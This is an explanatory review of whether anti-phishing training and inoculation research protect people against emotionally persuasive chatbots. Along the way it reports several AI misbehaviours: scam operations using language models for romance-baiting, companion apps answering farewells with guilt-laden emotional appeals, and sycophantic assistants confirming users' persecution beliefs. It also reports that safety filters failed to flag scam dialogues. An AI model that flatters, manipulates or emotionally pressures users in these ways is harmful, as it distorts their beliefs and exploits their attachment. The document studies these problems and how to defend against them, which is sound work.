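# Whether anti-phishing training protects people against emotionally persuasive AI

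## Phishing lures and warm chatbots: what is being compared

Anti-phishing training teaches people, usually employees, to spot fraudulent messages that appear to come from someone they trust. Many large organisations require it. Conversational AI systems can also influence people, some through weeks of friendly, attentive conversation that looks nothing like a phishing email. It is not known whether the training makes people any less susceptible to this kind of influence.

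An employee receives an email, apparently from her company's IT desk, warning that her password expires today and linking to a page where she can renew it. The page is a copy of the real one, and a thief collects whatever she types there. A few seconds of doubt would protect her, because the sender's address is slightly off and the link points to a strange domain. She would lose nothing by deleting the message.

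Suppose a man has talked with a chatbot most evenings for six weeks. Its replies are kind and mention details he shared weeks earlier, such as his sister's name and the date of his job interview. One night he describes a quarrel with his sister, and the chatbot suggests he might be happier without her. He knows he is talking to software. The message has no forged address or link to inspect, and he has looked forward to the conversation all day.

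### The basic terms

A phishing message impersonates a trusted sender to get the recipient to click, log in, pay or disclose something. The glossary of NIST, the US government's standards institute, lists several definitions of phishing, and not all of them require impersonation. In one, the perpetrator "masquerades as a legitimate business or reputable person". Another covers tricking people into disclosing sensitive personal information by deceptive computer-based means, which would include a fraudster's chatbot. The narrower definition is closer to common research usage. *TrainShield* (2026), a paper on security training, also treats impersonation as central, and attributes the success of phishing to routine, since attackers copy the way an organisation normally communicates and people respond as usual.

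Awareness training teaches people to recognise and report such attacks. NIST's *awareness training* entry describes a foundational programme for all personnel, often a course taken online or with an instructor. Embedded training happens on the job. *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice*, by Ho, Mirian and colleagues, describes employers sending simulated phishing emails to their own staff. Only those who click the link get a lesson, on a page that reveals the trick and explains how to spot the next one.

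In one scenario from *Breaking Bad Email Habits* (2026), the bait is a "Daily Deals" holiday promotion, and the page it links to shows an annotated screenshot of the email. The page points out the external sender and the link's destination, and describes emotional triggers as a tactic attackers use. The advice about emotional triggers probably has the best chance of helping against a warm chatbot, but several of the study's lures appeal to curiosity, authority or money rather than affection.

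Prebunking, also called inoculation, warns people about a manipulation and shows them a weakened example, with a rebuttal or explanation, before they meet the real one. *From Diagnosis to Inoculation* (Komissarov, 2026) traces the idea to the psychologist William McGuire, who modelled it on vaccination in 1961. A modern version is a 90-second video shown as an ad before a YouTube clip.

Emotionally persuasive AI is a conversational system that changes what people believe or do partly through warmth, flattery, empathy or a sense of relationship, whether or not anyone intended it. It can do this even when people know it isn't human. Kirk, Gabriel and colleagues (2025) argue in *Why human-AI relationships need socioaffective alignment* that human-like traits are enough to make an exchange feel social. They give the example of ELIZA, a simple 1960s program that imitated a psychotherapist. Its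 creator, Joseph Weizenbaum, had a secretary who had watched him work on it for months, but after a few exchanges with it she asked him to leave the room.

### Feature by feature

| Feature | Phishing lure | Emotionally persuasive AI |
|---|---|---|
| Length | Usually one message | Many turns, over days or months |
| Identity | False: a stranger under a trusted name | False in some cases; in others, an AI that the user knows to be an AI |
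| Visible cues | Odd address, mismatched link, sudden urgency | Often none in any single reply |
| What the person has to resist | One act, such as a click or a payment | A gradual change of mind, which may or may not end in an act |
| Standing of the contact | Unwanted, and free to ignore | Valued, and painful to give up |

These are typical cases, and real attacks differ from them. Aydin (2025), in *Think First, Verify Always*, imagines a researcher who gets a colleague's email about a new finding on Monday, a newsletter item on the same subject on Wednesday and a conference invitation on Friday. One attacker sends all three, and delivers the malware only after the messages have made each other believable. A prolonged phishing campaign can therefore share some of the features in the right-hand column.

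Of the five rows, visible cues probably cause the most trouble for training. Training can point to the warning signs in a phishing email. In one version of the embedded training that Ho and colleagues studied, the page showed employees the email they had fallen for, with the warning signs marked in red. A six-week conversation may contain no sentence that could be marked this way. *Engagement-Optimized Care* (2026), which examines the use of chatbots for emotional support, describes a consistently affirming tone, the omission of counter-evidence, and framing that supports the user's reading of events without openly endorsing it. These habits add up over repeated exchanges and rarely show in an individual reply. The same paper cites research in which people were much worse at recognising an AI's bias when it favoured their own views.

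The difference in the last row means that refusing when in doubt can do more harm with a companion chatbot than with an email. An employee who wrongly deletes a genuine email causes a small delay, but a lonely person who wrongly gives up a chatbot may lose a source of comfort. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) cites earlier work that found conversations with AI companions can relieve loneliness.

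### Who controls the AI

"Warm AI" covers situations that call for different defences, and the clearest way to divide them is by who controls the system.

A criminal may use the AI to pose as a person. The best-documented example is romance-baiting, a fraud in which the scammer builds an emotional bond before steering the victim into a fake investment. *Love, Lies, and Language Models* (Gressel, Pankajakshan et al., 2025) draws on interviews with 145 insiders from scam operations and five victims, and divides the fraud into three stages. In the "Hook", operators contact strangers in bulk, for instance by pretending to text a wrong number, and drop those with little money or interest. In the "Line", they write to the target daily for weeks or months, mirror the target's interests and casually mention their own investment success. In the "Sinker", senior staff take over, show the victim small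 early gains and press for larger sums. In one division in Myanmar, 87% of the roughly 300 staff worked on the Hook and the Line. That work is mostly scripted conversation, which a language model can take over, and insiders reported that scam operations already use such models.

This impostor is the closest to phishing, since it uses a false identity to steal money. But the request for money comes from someone the victim has known for weeks, and each earlier message looks harmless on its own. Gressel and colleagues ran romance-baiting dialogues through popular safety filters, which flagged none of them.

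A business or a political campaign may instead set up a chatbot to sell or persuade. The user can know that the chatbot is an AI but cannot see the instructions behind it. Researchers recreate this situation in the laboratory. In *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026), participants stated a belief and then had at least three exchanges with a language model that tried to shift it. *AI Watchdog* (2026) concerns "dark patterns", or manipulative design, in conversation and tests whether people go along with the decisions the AI steers them towards. The standard phishing check, confirming that the sender is who they claim to be, is of little use here because a shop's chatbot really does belong to the shop.

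The remaining situation is a companion or assistant designed to flatter users or keep them using it. Companion apps make money from advertising, subscriptions and in-app purchases, so they earn more when people use them longer. De Freitas and colleagues found that six popular apps responded to 37% of 1,200 farewells with emotional appeals. Some appeals were along the lines of "You're leaving already?", while others tempted the user with a selfie the companion had supposedly just taken.

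With general-purpose assistants, the emotional pull can arise without anyone planning it. Developers train models partly on human ratings of their answers, and *We Need Large Language Models Optimized For Our Well-Being* (2026) explains how ratings that reward affirmation teach a model to conflate emotional support with agreement. The result is usually called sycophancy, a tendency to put agreement or flattery ahead of accuracy. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) analysed 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's assistant Claude. Severe cases were rare, fewer than one conversation in a thousand, but they included replies that confirmed users' stories of persecution. In other conversations, users repeatedly asked what to write to a romantic interest and apparently sent the answers word for word. Users rated conversations with this potential for harm more favourably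 than average. Komissarov notes that the distortion is a structural property of the system, not an adversary's strategy, so a course on spotting attackers has no attacker to identify.

A hired persuader promotes a particular belief or purchase, while a companion's appeals mostly encourage more conversation. The two can overlap, since a companion app is also a business.

### What it would mean for training to carry over

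Transfer means applying something learned in one setting to a different one. In *Testing Enhances the Transfer of Learning*, Carpenter (2012) describes a continuum from near transfer, such as applying a rule from one physical-science problem to another, to far transfer, such as using a principle from a military problem to solve a medical one.

Psychologists argued for a century about whether far transfer happens. In *When and where do we apply what we learn?*, Barnett and Ceci (2002) attribute the disagreement to researchers comparing unlike cases, and they divide the distance between two settings into nine dimensions. Three concern content, or what a person carries over: the kind of skill, the change in performance that counts as success, and the demands on memory. The other six concern context: field of knowledge, physical place, time elapsed, purpose, social setting and medium.

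Whether phishing training carries over to a companion app depends heavily on what the course taught. "Check the sender's address" doesn't apply there, but "When a message works on your feelings and then asks for something, stop and check with somebody else" might. Remembering to use the lesson is a harder obstacle. People taking a security quiz know they are being tested, whereas someone talking to a companion app would have to notice unprompted that an old lesson applies, when nothing feels wrong.

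The context also changes on almost every dimension. He learned about computer security at work, and now he is at home, talking about his family and looking for comfort. An email stays the same while he examines it, but a chatbot answers his objections. Months may pass between the course and the conversation, and weeks pass between the first kind reply and the suggestion about his sister. By this measure, a phishing email with a new pretext is near transfer, an impostor on a messaging app is further from the training, and a flattering AI companion is further still.

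This distance matters because it affects whether training transfers. *Transitive Expert Error and Routing Problems in Complex AI Systems* (2026) summarises research showing that near transfer succeeds fairly often, since the two settings share both their surface and their underlying structure. Far transfer often fails when surface differences hide a common structure and nobody supplies a hint. The paper also discusses the opposite problem, in which settings look alike but work differently. Phishing training could plausibly cause this problem, since someone who has learned to check whether a sender is genuine might correctly conclude that a companion app is genuine and then become less wary of it.

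None of this rules out transfer. *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026) treats transfer as a separate design goal that teaching does not automatically achieve, and points to prebunking games that target manipulation techniques instead of single false claims. Barnett and Ceci find substantial evidence of transfer under some conditions but no evidence either way under other important ones, and they advise against looking for a single figure for far transfer. It is therefore more useful to ask which parts of a lesson carry over to which new settings.

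Anti-phishing training has carried over to chatbots if people comply less with harmful steering and lose no trust in honest help. Without the second condition, a course that frightened people away from every chatbot would count as a success. The definition of "harmful" must also cover cases where nobody is lying. Sharma and colleagues define an interaction as harmful to the extent that it leaves people with inaccurate beliefs or with value judgements that are not authentically theirs, or leads them to act against their values. They state explicitly that relying on advice is not harmful in itself.

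People may notice that a chatbot is manipulating them and still go along with it, so *AI Watchdog* records recognition and compliance separately. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* measures participants' general trust in AI before and after the conversation. This is a sensible check, but only a comparison with an honest chatbot would show whether people whose trust dropped had become more discerning or merely more suspicious.

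### The missing test

No published study appears to have trained people against phishing and then measured how they respond to a warm AI persuader. Aydin's study comes closest, though no participant had to resist a chatbot. In May 2025, 151 adults in the United States took one of two three-minute lessons, either on threats from AI or on conventional security topics such as software updates, backups and passwords, and then answered 18 questions. The AI group scored 65% and the conventional group 57%. Some advantage was to be expected, because the questions covered the same five principles as the AI lesson. Because every participant took a lesson, it is also unclear whether the conventional one helped at all.

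A direct test would randomly assign people to phishing training or no training, wait some weeks, and then have them talk for many days with a friendly chatbot whose advice is sometimes sound and sometimes harmful. Without such a test, we have to rely on indirect evidence. Field trials of phishing training, such as the eight-month experiment that Ho and colleagues ran with more than 19,500 hospital employees, measure whether training protects people against phishing itself. If it does little against phishing, large benefits against other kinds of manipulation are hard to believe. Studies of prebunking, and of training against unfamiliar lures and channels, provide evidence on how well training carries over to other threats. Komissarov proposes prebunking against flattery by AI but describes the idea as empirically untested.

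Experiments with warnings come closer to testing the threat of emotionally persuasive AI, because their participants face an AI that is actually trying to influence them. In *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026), people talked with a manipulative agent, and some of them saw on-screen flags that exposed its tactics and hidden incentives. However, a warning shown during a conversation is much easier to use than training from months earlier, and the whole session took 30 minutes. Research on companion apps deals with actual attachment and with users who know they are talking to software, but knowing that is very different from having been trained. The evidence is also thinnest for long relationships. Kirk and colleagues point out that much of what scientists know about how people respond to computers comes from single-session experiments.

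## Three views of how to protect people

Nobody has directly tested whether anti-phishing training protects people against emotionally persuasive AI, so the debate about how to protect them relies on older work in persuasion research, computer security and public policy. The disagreement is mostly about where to focus effort. Some would prepare people in advance, others would change the systems people use and the rules that govern those systems, and a third group would give people the right information at the right moment and let them decide. Almost none of the older work covered companion chatbots, so all three groups have to extrapolate from other settings.

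### Teaching people to resist in advance

The case for teaching begins with the work of William McGuire, the psychologist behind inoculation theory. In the early 1960s he studied "cultural truisms", beliefs that nobody disputes, such as the belief that everyone should brush their teeth after every meal. People are very sure of these beliefs but surprisingly easy to talk out of them. In *The Effectiveness of Supportive and Refutational Defenses in Immunizing and Restoring Beliefs*, McGuire (1961) attributed this to a habit of avoiding counterarguments. People who have never heard an argument against toothbrushing have never had to defend it, so they are poorly prepared to resist one, just as a person who grew up without germs is poorly prepared to resist disease.

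Inoculation supplies the missing exposure in two steps. First, the person has to feel a threat, meaning she realises that someone could attack her belief and perhaps win. A teacher can announce the attack or let her run into a counterargument she didn't expect. The second step is refutation in advance, where she reads a weak version of the attack together with the reasons it fails. One of McGuire's passages, for example, dealt with the belief that everyone should see a doctor once a year. It raised the objection that universal check-ups would swamp medical facilities, then rebutted it in detail. The threat motivates her to build defences, using the rebuttal as material. In theory, she then thinks of further arguments herself, which should help against attacks the lesson never mentioned.

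McGuire tested this on 168 students at the University of Illinois, who thought they were trying out a test of analytic thinking for selecting government personnel. They read passages of about 600 words and underlined the main points. Some passages attacked a truism, and others defended it, either by rebutting counterarguments or by giving supporting reasons. Afterwards the students rated their beliefs on a 15-point scale.

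| What students read about a truism | Average belief afterwards |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 12.4 |
| An attack, with no defence | 9.9 |
| Supporting reasons and an attack | 10.5 |
| Rebuttals and an attack that used the same arguments | 12.2 |
| Rebuttals and an attack that used new arguments | 9.8 |
| Both kinds of defence and an attack that used new arguments | 11.5 |

Rebuttals protected the belief almost completely against the arguments they had covered, but not at all against new ones. Supporting reasons alone did little, but adding them to the rebuttals reduced the damage from new arguments by more than half. Two earlier experiments had found that rebuttals alone did help against new arguments, and McGuire suspected that timing explained the difference. Those experiments left two days or a week between lesson and attack, which gave people time to think of their own arguments, while this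 one took place in a single two-hour session. The table also pools defences that came before the attack with those that came after it, because the order made no reliable difference. This counts against the view that protection has to come first, although a single session may also have been too short to show an effect of order.

*Sixty Years Later* (Fransen, Mollen and colleagues, 2023) repeated McGuire's first inoculation experiment with 679 students in the Netherlands, leaving two to seven days between lesson and attack, and found the same basic effect. Belief fell by 2.2 points on the same scale among students who had no lesson, 2.4 among those who had read supporting reasons, and 1.4 among those who had read rebuttals. The students who had read rebuttals started slightly lower, so after the attack they were only 0.6 points above those with no lesson. On one of the two topics, the benefits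 of antibiotics, inoculation didn't reliably beat having no lesson. The researchers also struggled to find truisms, since none of McGuire's originals reached their cut-off in a pilot survey.

The broadest support comes from John Banas and Stephen Rains, who pooled 54 tests of the theory in 2010. Inoculated people resisted a later attack about 0.43 standard deviations better than people with no lesson, and about 0.22 better than people who had read supporting reasons. The larger figure means that roughly two in three inoculated people resist better than the average person without a lesson. The analysis leaves out McGuire's own experiments because he reported too few statistics. Resistance seemed to weaken after about two weeks, though the decline wasn't statistically significant. Stronger feelings of threat didn't bring significantly more resistance, which is odd because the theory uses threat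 to explain why inoculation works.

Banas and Rains also found no significant difference between attacks that used the rebutted arguments and attacks that used new ones. Researchers call this resistance to new arguments "umbrella protection". It is probably the theory's most important claim for warm AI, because no lesson can list everything a chatbot might say. But the new arguments in those studies concerned the same belief. A lesson on email would have to generalize much further to help in a companion app than a lesson on vaccination does to help against an unfamiliar objection to vaccination.

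False claims appear faster than anyone can rebut them, so Sander van der Linden, Jon Roozenbeek, Stephan Lewandowsky and others moved towards teaching people to recognise techniques of manipulation, such as scapegoating, false dilemmas and fake experts. The same few techniques appear in thousands of messages, so someone who learns to recognise a fake expert on climate change should also recognise one on vaccines. The researchers also try to teach people early, because a correction often fails to fully undo a false belief. Their lessons include short videos and a game in which players produce misinformation. The lessons also cover emotional language, which makes this work more relevant to warm AI than McGuire's passages on health.

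Fransen and colleagues see this as a different process from McGuire's. His method strengthens a particular belief, whereas a lesson on techniques trains people to recognise manipulation, and they point out that someone can know a message is misleading and still be influenced by it. For the man whose chatbot suggested that he might be happier without his sister, "Stay close to your family" is a good candidate for a truism, since he has probably never had to defend it. A lesson in McGuire's style could rebut the case for cutting her off before he hears it, while a lesson on techniques would leave him to notice what the chatbot was doing. McGuire cautioned against assuming that his results would hold when people choose the exposure themselves or when the attack comes from friends. People choose to use companion apps, and many users see the app as a friend.

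He may also half agree with the chatbot before he gets any training. Josh Compton, a communication scholar, distinguishes preventive inoculation from therapeutic inoculation, which is for people who already hold the belief it targets. Some experiments have found that inoculation also helps these people.

#### Knowing how persuasion works

Consumer researchers have a broader account of what people could learn. In 1994, Marian Friestad and Peter Wright published their persuasion knowledge model, which holds that people encounter persuasion throughout their lives and develop theories about it. A customer in a clothes shop knows something about coats and about the shop assistant. She also knows something about selling in general: what sellers want, which tactics they use and how a customer can respond. Friestad and Wright call this her persuasion knowledge.

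Friestad and Wright's model is most useful here for its idea that an action changes meaning for people once they recognise it as a persuasion tactic. A customer may enjoy a shop assistant's compliment on how a coat looks until she realises it is a sales tactic. She then treats it as information about the assistant, and may trust him less. Friestad and Wright distinguished persuasion knowledge from resistance, though. The customer can spot the tactic and still buy the coat because she wanted one. Likewise, someone who enjoys a companion app could understand exactly why it sends an affectionate message at bedtime and still be glad to get it.

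Warning people takes less effort than training them, and there is a good deal of evidence on what warnings do. *Forewarned and Forearmed* (Wood and Quinn, 2003) combined experiments in which researchers told people, at most 15 minutes ahead, that they were about to receive a message opposing their views. In 17 studies that measured attitudes after the message, warned people moved towards it 0.38 standard deviations less than unwarned people. In seven studies that compared warned people with people who saw no message, the warned group still shifted somewhat towards the message, although that estimate is uncertain.

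The analysis suggests that warnings work by prompting people to argue back in their heads, which they do only if they care about the subject and have some attention to spare. In six experiments that varied how much the topic mattered to people personally, the effect was 0.92 for topics with immediate consequences for them and practically zero for the rest. In three experiments that gave people a distracting task between the warning and the message, the protection disappeared. Wood and Quinn give the example of a telephone salesperson whose overly friendly greeting puts the listener on guard. Users come to a companion app for friendliness, so a friendly message there is unlikely to put them on guard.

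In the same analysis, people who had been warned but had not yet heard the message had already moved towards its position, by 0.37 standard deviations across 20 studies. The shift was large when the warning mentioned an expert and absent when it mentioned a peer. Wood and Quinn think people were protecting their self-image, since someone who expects to lose an argument can avoid feeling gullible by agreeing beforehand. The shift largely vanished when researchers cancelled the message and gave way to resistance when they delivered it, so it may not matter much in practice. Still, it is a reason to be cautious about campaigns that describe AI as an irresistible persuader.

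Like most work on inoculation, these experiments are limited because they test messages that contradict what people believe, while sycophantic chatbots mostly agree with their users. If a woman already suspects that her colleagues are plotting against her, strengthening that belief would harm her, and a chatbot that confirms it gives her nothing to argue against.

#### Showing people that they can be fooled

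People often accept that advertising works on others but doubt that it works on them. In *Dispelling the Illusion of Invulnerability* (2002), Sagarin, Cialdini and Rice tried to weaken that confidence. They taught students to tell honest uses of authority in advertisements from dishonest ones, such as an ad in which the "expert" has no relevant expertise. After the lesson, the students found dishonest ads less persuasive and honest ads more persuasive. A lesson that merely made them cynical would have made both less persuasive. In a further study, the resistance extended to ads the students hadn't seen, lasted beyond the session and appeared outside the laboratory.

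Sagarin and colleagues' last experiment compared telling people that they were vulnerable with showing them. Some students first rated an ad with a bogus expert. The researchers then pointed to the students' ratings and explained that anyone who had found the ad convincing had been taken in. This produced the most resistance, while asserting that everyone is vulnerable did much less. The researchers concluded that a successful lesson has to convey both that the source is trying to manipulate people unfairly and that the learner is personally susceptible.

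Embedded phishing training fits similar reasoning, since only employees who have just clicked a link in a fake phishing email see the lesson. An equivalent for warm AI would let a chatbot win users over with harmless flattery and then show them how it did so. This would be harder to stage than a fake email because users may see no reason to regret liking a chatbot that was nice to them, whereas clicking a phishing link is clearly a mistake.

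Komissarov proposes a similar approach for AI literacy courses. Learners would go through three stages: enthusiasm, disillusionment and calibration. At first the AI's fluent answers impress them. Then it makes a mistake that embarrasses them, perhaps by inventing a citation, and the embarrassment serves as McGuire's threat. Eventually they learn to judge when to accept an answer, when to check it and when to ask a human expert. In an online course with 57 students, an AI enthusiastically praised one student's statistical method but missed a basic design error, which a classmate spotted immediately. After that, the student routinely asked the AI what was wrong with a plan before asking it for approval.

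This is still a proposal supported by anecdotes. The course had no control group, and Komissarov took no validated measure of trust before and after. Komissarov also likens telling students that AI systems make things up to the supporting reasons that had little effect in McGuire's experiments. That comparison is doubtful, because McGuire's supporting reasons reassured people that they were right, whereas a statement that an AI may mislead them is closer to a forewarning, and forewarnings did produce resistance. For companion apps, the most important gap is that the course teaches people to use AI better but doesn't deal with how they relate to it emotionally, as Komissarov concedes. A student who has caught a chatbot overpraising her statistical work may still not notice, or mind, personal flattery.

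### Building protection into systems and rules

Many security researchers think teaching puts too much of a burden on people. In 1999 Anne Adams and Angela Sasse published *Users Are Not the Enemy*, a study of workplace passwords based on 139 questionnaire responses and 30 interviews in two organisations. Security departments tended to regard employees as careless, but the employees had to remember several passwords and keep changing them. About half of the respondents wrote their passwords down, and some used a series, such as the same name followed by 1, 2 and 3.

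Adams and Sasse concluded that the security rules had caused much of this behaviour. The departments had imposed a mechanism without finding out how people worked or how much they could remember. They had also told employees very little about the threats, so employees made up their own ideas of what was dangerous. Adams and Sasse objected to organisations that design something unworkable and then send users on a course, but they didn't object to teaching itself. They wanted more openness about threats and practical help with choosing passwords.

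Ten years later, in *So Long, and No Thanks for the Externalities*, Microsoft researcher Cormac Herley argued that people who ignore security advice are usually behaving rationally, because following it would burden them more than the attacks do. Suppose an attack hits 1% of users each year and each victim loses 10 hours dealing with the damage. That averages a tenth of an hour per user per year, or about one second a day. Advice that takes more than a second a day to follow wastes more time than it saves, even if it works perfectly.

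Herley applied the same reasoning to phishing. Valuing people's time at twice the US minimum wage, he estimated that if every American internet user spent one minute a day inspecting web addresses, the lost time would be worth around $16 billion a year. He put the direct losses from phishing at about $60 million. The figures are old and disputable, but the gap is so wide that even large corrections would not close it. His calculation also leaves out losses to employers, for whom one stolen password can expose a whole network. A company may therefore have good reason to demand vigilance that would make little sense for its employees as private individuals.

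Nearly every input to Herley's argument changes for warm AI. The damage can be far greater than 10 lost hours, as when a romance scam takes someone's savings. Vigilance is also more of a burden. Checking a web address takes a few seconds, but staying on guard through six weeks of friendly conversation would spoil much of the enjoyment. Severe cases were rare in the conversations that Sharma and colleagues analysed, so a constantly suspicious user would direct nearly all her effort at harmless exchanges. Herley's argument is therefore strong against advice to distrust every kind reply, but much weaker against a simple rule for rare occasions, such as talking to somebody else before sending money.

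The company that runs a chatbot is also better placed than a user to notice harmful patterns. Sharma and colleagues could identify such patterns because they had many conversations to compare. A user has only her own, where the chatbot's agreement may look like evidence that she is right. The company can compare conversations on a large scale and change the model for everyone at once, including people who would never sign up for a course.

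The behavioural scientists Nick Chater and George Loewenstein made a more general version of this case in *The i-Frame and the s-Frame*. An i-frame remedy tries to improve what individuals do under existing rules, while an s-frame remedy changes the system itself, for example with a tax, a ban or a mandatory standard. Both men once championed i-frame remedies, but they now think the results have been disappointing and that the approach has led behavioural public policy astray.

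Chater and Loewenstein argue that companies that do well under the current rules have a motive to present social problems as failures of individual responsibility. One of their examples is the oil company BP, which helped to popularise the personal carbon footprint. They also worry that small remedies displace large ones. In experiments that Loewenstein ran with David Hagmann and Emily Ho, people were less likely to back a carbon tax if they could also choose a policy that enrolled households in green energy by default. Telling people how little the default would achieve reduced this effect.

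The charge would apply to companion apps. A page of tips on healthy use costs the maker almost nothing, while giving up emotional appeals when users say goodbye might reduce its revenue. A regulator who accepted the tips as sufficient would leave the maker's incentive to use those appeals unchanged.

*Behavioral and Brain Sciences* published the article with replies from other researchers. Some argued that the two frames are hard to separate. Automatic pension enrolment, for example, works by exploiting individual inertia, but it looks like a change to the system when a government requires every employer to offer it. Critics also questioned whether individual remedies reduce support for larger reforms. The evidence is mixed, and people who have learned about a problem may be more willing to vote for a solution. Others argued that reform is slow and often fails, so people need ways to cope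 in the meantime. Chater and Loewenstein want behavioural scientists to put much more of their effort into designing better rules and winning support for them, without abandoning individual remedies altogether.

How well this argument applies to AI depends on who controls the system. It applies very well to a company with a business model and a legal address. A criminal who runs his own chatbot will ignore any standard for chatbots, and rules could affect him only indirectly, through the banks and messaging services he uses. If those fail to stop him, the victim has only their own judgement to rely on.

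### Telling people at the right moment

Someone can know how salespeople operate and forget it during a pleasant conversation. Margaret Campbell and Amna Kirmani studied this in 2000, in experiments about a salesperson dealing with a customer. When the selling motive wasn't obvious, people in the customer's position, who also had to think about the conversation, judged the salesperson to be more sincere than onlookers did. When the motive was obvious, both groups used what they knew about persuasion. Supporters of timely information can conclude that many people already have the knowledge they need, and that the task is to bring it to mind when it counts.

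One way to protect people is intent disclosure, which means telling them what the AI has been instructed to persuade them of. A notice that an assistant has instructions to recommend its owner's insurance policies gives the user of a companion app information she could not have worked out for herself. Identity disclosure, which means telling her that she is talking to an AI, adds nothing because she knew that when she installed the app. Intent disclosure also demands very little skill from the user. In Wood and Quinn's analysis, warnings that mentioned only an intention to persuade produced about as much resistance (0.45 standard deviations) as warnings that gave the topic and the position (0.42).

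But those warnings came minutes before a single message. A notice at the start of a six-week relationship would have lost its effect long before the suggestion about the sister. A just-in-time warning appears during the conversation, when a detector picks up manipulation, so it doesn't rely on anyone remembering an earlier notice or a course. It also partly answers Herley, because the user can relax until the alert appears.

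This approach shifts the difficulty from the user to the detector. A system that flags individual replies will miss influence that builds up over many harmless ones. If it raises more alerts to compensate, it will have the problem Herley described with browser warnings about website security certificates. As far as he could tell, practically all of them were false alarms, and people who learn to ignore false alarms will also click past a real one. An alert in a companion app would also criticise the companion in the middle of a conversation the user values, and she might well take the companion's side.

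Intent disclosure also has a gap, because some harmful influence doesn't come from an instruction. If a model flatters people because its training rewarded agreement, an honest notice would have to describe that training. It is unclear whether people would think of such a notice while the model was complimenting them.

People who design such messages disagree about whether the messages should teach anything. Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein define a nudge as a change in how choices are presented that steers people in a predictable direction without forbidding any option or significantly changing the financial incentives. An app's suggestion to take a break after an hour is a nudge. In 2017 Ralph Hertwig and Till Grüne-Yanoff contrasted nudging with boosting, which aims to teach a skill that people can use for their own ends. Teaching someone to ask a chatbot for the best argument against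 her own plan would be a boost. She has to cooperate, because learning a skill takes effort, and afterwards she decides when to use it.

A practical way to tell a nudge from a boost is to remove the intervention and see whether its effect lasts. An alert is a nudge if people spot manipulation only while it is on the screen, but it has worked as a boost if naming the tactic leaves them better at noticing it unaided. Embedded phishing training tries to produce a boost by teaching people at a well-chosen moment.

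An on-screen warning helps only where somebody has installed it, and a scammer's chatbot won't come with one. People can use a skill anywhere, but they have to recognise when it applies, which is again the problem of far transfer. A company whose revenue grows with time spent in the app also has little reason to interrupt its own product, so someone else, such as a regulator, may have to supply timely warnings or require them.

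### Where the views part

Most of the people quoted above would accept some mixture of lessons, rules and warnings, but they would disagree about how much to rely on each. Their disagreement depends on five questions that evidence can help settle.

1. **Does phishing training reduce phishing?** Those who favour teaching need it to work at least here, where the lesson and the threat match closely. Adams, Sasse and Herley give reasons to expect small gains, because the training adds to the workload of people who have other jobs to do.
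2. **Does prebunking sharpen judgement or only spread suspicion?** Sagarin and colleagues found that honest ads gained from their lesson while dishonest ones lost. If lessons on manipulation usually lower trust in everything, they impose the kind of cost Herley described, and a lonely person with a harmless chatbot would pay it too.
3. **Does the learning carry over to new lures and channels?** Umbrella protection covers new arguments about the same belief. An employee who trained on email needs it to stretch to phone calls, unfamiliar pretexts and eventually conversations that contain no lure at all. The less it stretches, the more the work falls to systems and to warnings on the spot.
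4. **Do warnings weaken persuasion by a chatbot?** The forewarning studies involved a fixed message that could not answer back. A chatbot can respond to the doubts a warning raises, and the conversation may be absorbing enough to act as the distraction that wiped out the effect in the laboratory.
5. **Does knowing help inside a relationship?** Friestad and Wright expect a tactic to change its meaning once a person recognises it. Someone attached to a companion may recognise the tactic and value the affection regardless. In that case neither a course nor a well-timed notice would achieve much, and the argument for changing how companies build these systems would be considerably stronger.

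## Does phishing training reduce phishing?

Phishing training probably reduces clicks on phishing emails, but not by much. In the largest randomised trial, trained employees had a failure rate about 2 percentage points lower than untrained ones. Another large trial found no reliable difference, and in a third the trained employees clicked more. Many published estimates of the benefit are much larger, but most of them come from studies that gave people a quiz instead of a phishing email, or that had no untrained group for comparison.

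### Quiz scores and clicks

*Enhancing User Resilience Against AI-Augmented Phishing* (2026) describes a small trial with a common design. The researchers divided 51 students at an American university into three groups. One used the researchers' own training tool for 30 minutes, another used a commercial product, and the third had no training. Everyone then answered 25 multiple-choice questions about email phishing. The trained students had just finished the lesson, and all the students knew the quiz was about phishing, whereas an employee reading email at work usually has neither advantage.

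*Assessing the effect of cybersecurity training on end-users* (Prümmer, van Steen and van den Berg, 2024) combined 69 studies of security training, including training on subjects other than phishing. Overall, training improved results by 0.75 standard deviations. It improved knowledge, attitudes and other things that are supposed to lead to safer behaviour by 1.02 standard deviations, but behaviour itself by only 0.36. The 95% confidence interval for behaviour ran from -0.09 to 0.80, which includes zero.

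Prümmer and colleagues conclude that current training is clearly unable to change behaviour. That conclusion is too strong, because the interval also includes effects as large as the overall average. *The way forward for cybersecurity training programs*, a post by one of the researchers on the Leiden Security and Global Affairs Blog, reports that some of the 33 studies of behaviour relied on what people said they did. It also reports that no teaching method, whether games, presentations or discussion, was reliably better than another.

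Even the gains in knowledge may not last. Ho and colleagues cite research in which quiz scores returned to their starting level four or five months after a lesson, and another study in which the improvement disappeared within a month.

### Before and after

Companies often judge their training by whether staff click on fewer simulated phishing emails over time. In *Sustaining Cyber Awareness*, Tóth, Dubniczky and colleagues (2025) followed more than 1,300 employees at 20 European companies in the same holding company through 2024. Each employee received up to ten simulated emails, and anyone who fell for one had to complete a short course before returning to normal work. The failure rate fell from 8.5% in January, before the mandatory training began, to an average of 4.2% in the last three months of the year.

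The study had no untrained group, so it can't show how much of this fall the training caused. Some emails were much more convincing than others. A fake notice that someone had mentioned the recipient in Jira, a project-tracking program, fooled 36% of recipients, while two other emails fooled nobody. If a company sends less convincing emails later in the year, its staff will appear to have learned something. Holidays also affect the rate, which fell to its lowest point, 2.8%, in August, when most employees were away.

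Tóth and colleagues also report that about 70% of employees who fell for one email never fell for another, and they credit the immediate feedback. But chance alone would produce a figure at least that high. On average, 5.1% of the emails succeeded. If each of ten emails had that chance of fooling any employee, and nobody learned anything, about 78% of the employees who fell for one email would never fall for another.

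Training vendors publish the most impressive before-and-after figures. KnowBe4's *2026 Phishing by Industry Benchmarking Report* (2026) reports that 33.2% of employees are likely to engage with a phishing email before training, and that a full year of training cuts this share by 87%. The headline of the company's press release gives the reduction as 79%, but the same release gives a final rate of 4.2%, which would be a fall of 87%. KnowBe4 says the data cover 42 million simulations and 14.8 million users. A sample that large removes nearly all random error, but without an untrained group for comparison, it can't show how much of the fall was due to training. The 87% also describes organisations that kept training for a full year, which may differ from those that stopped.

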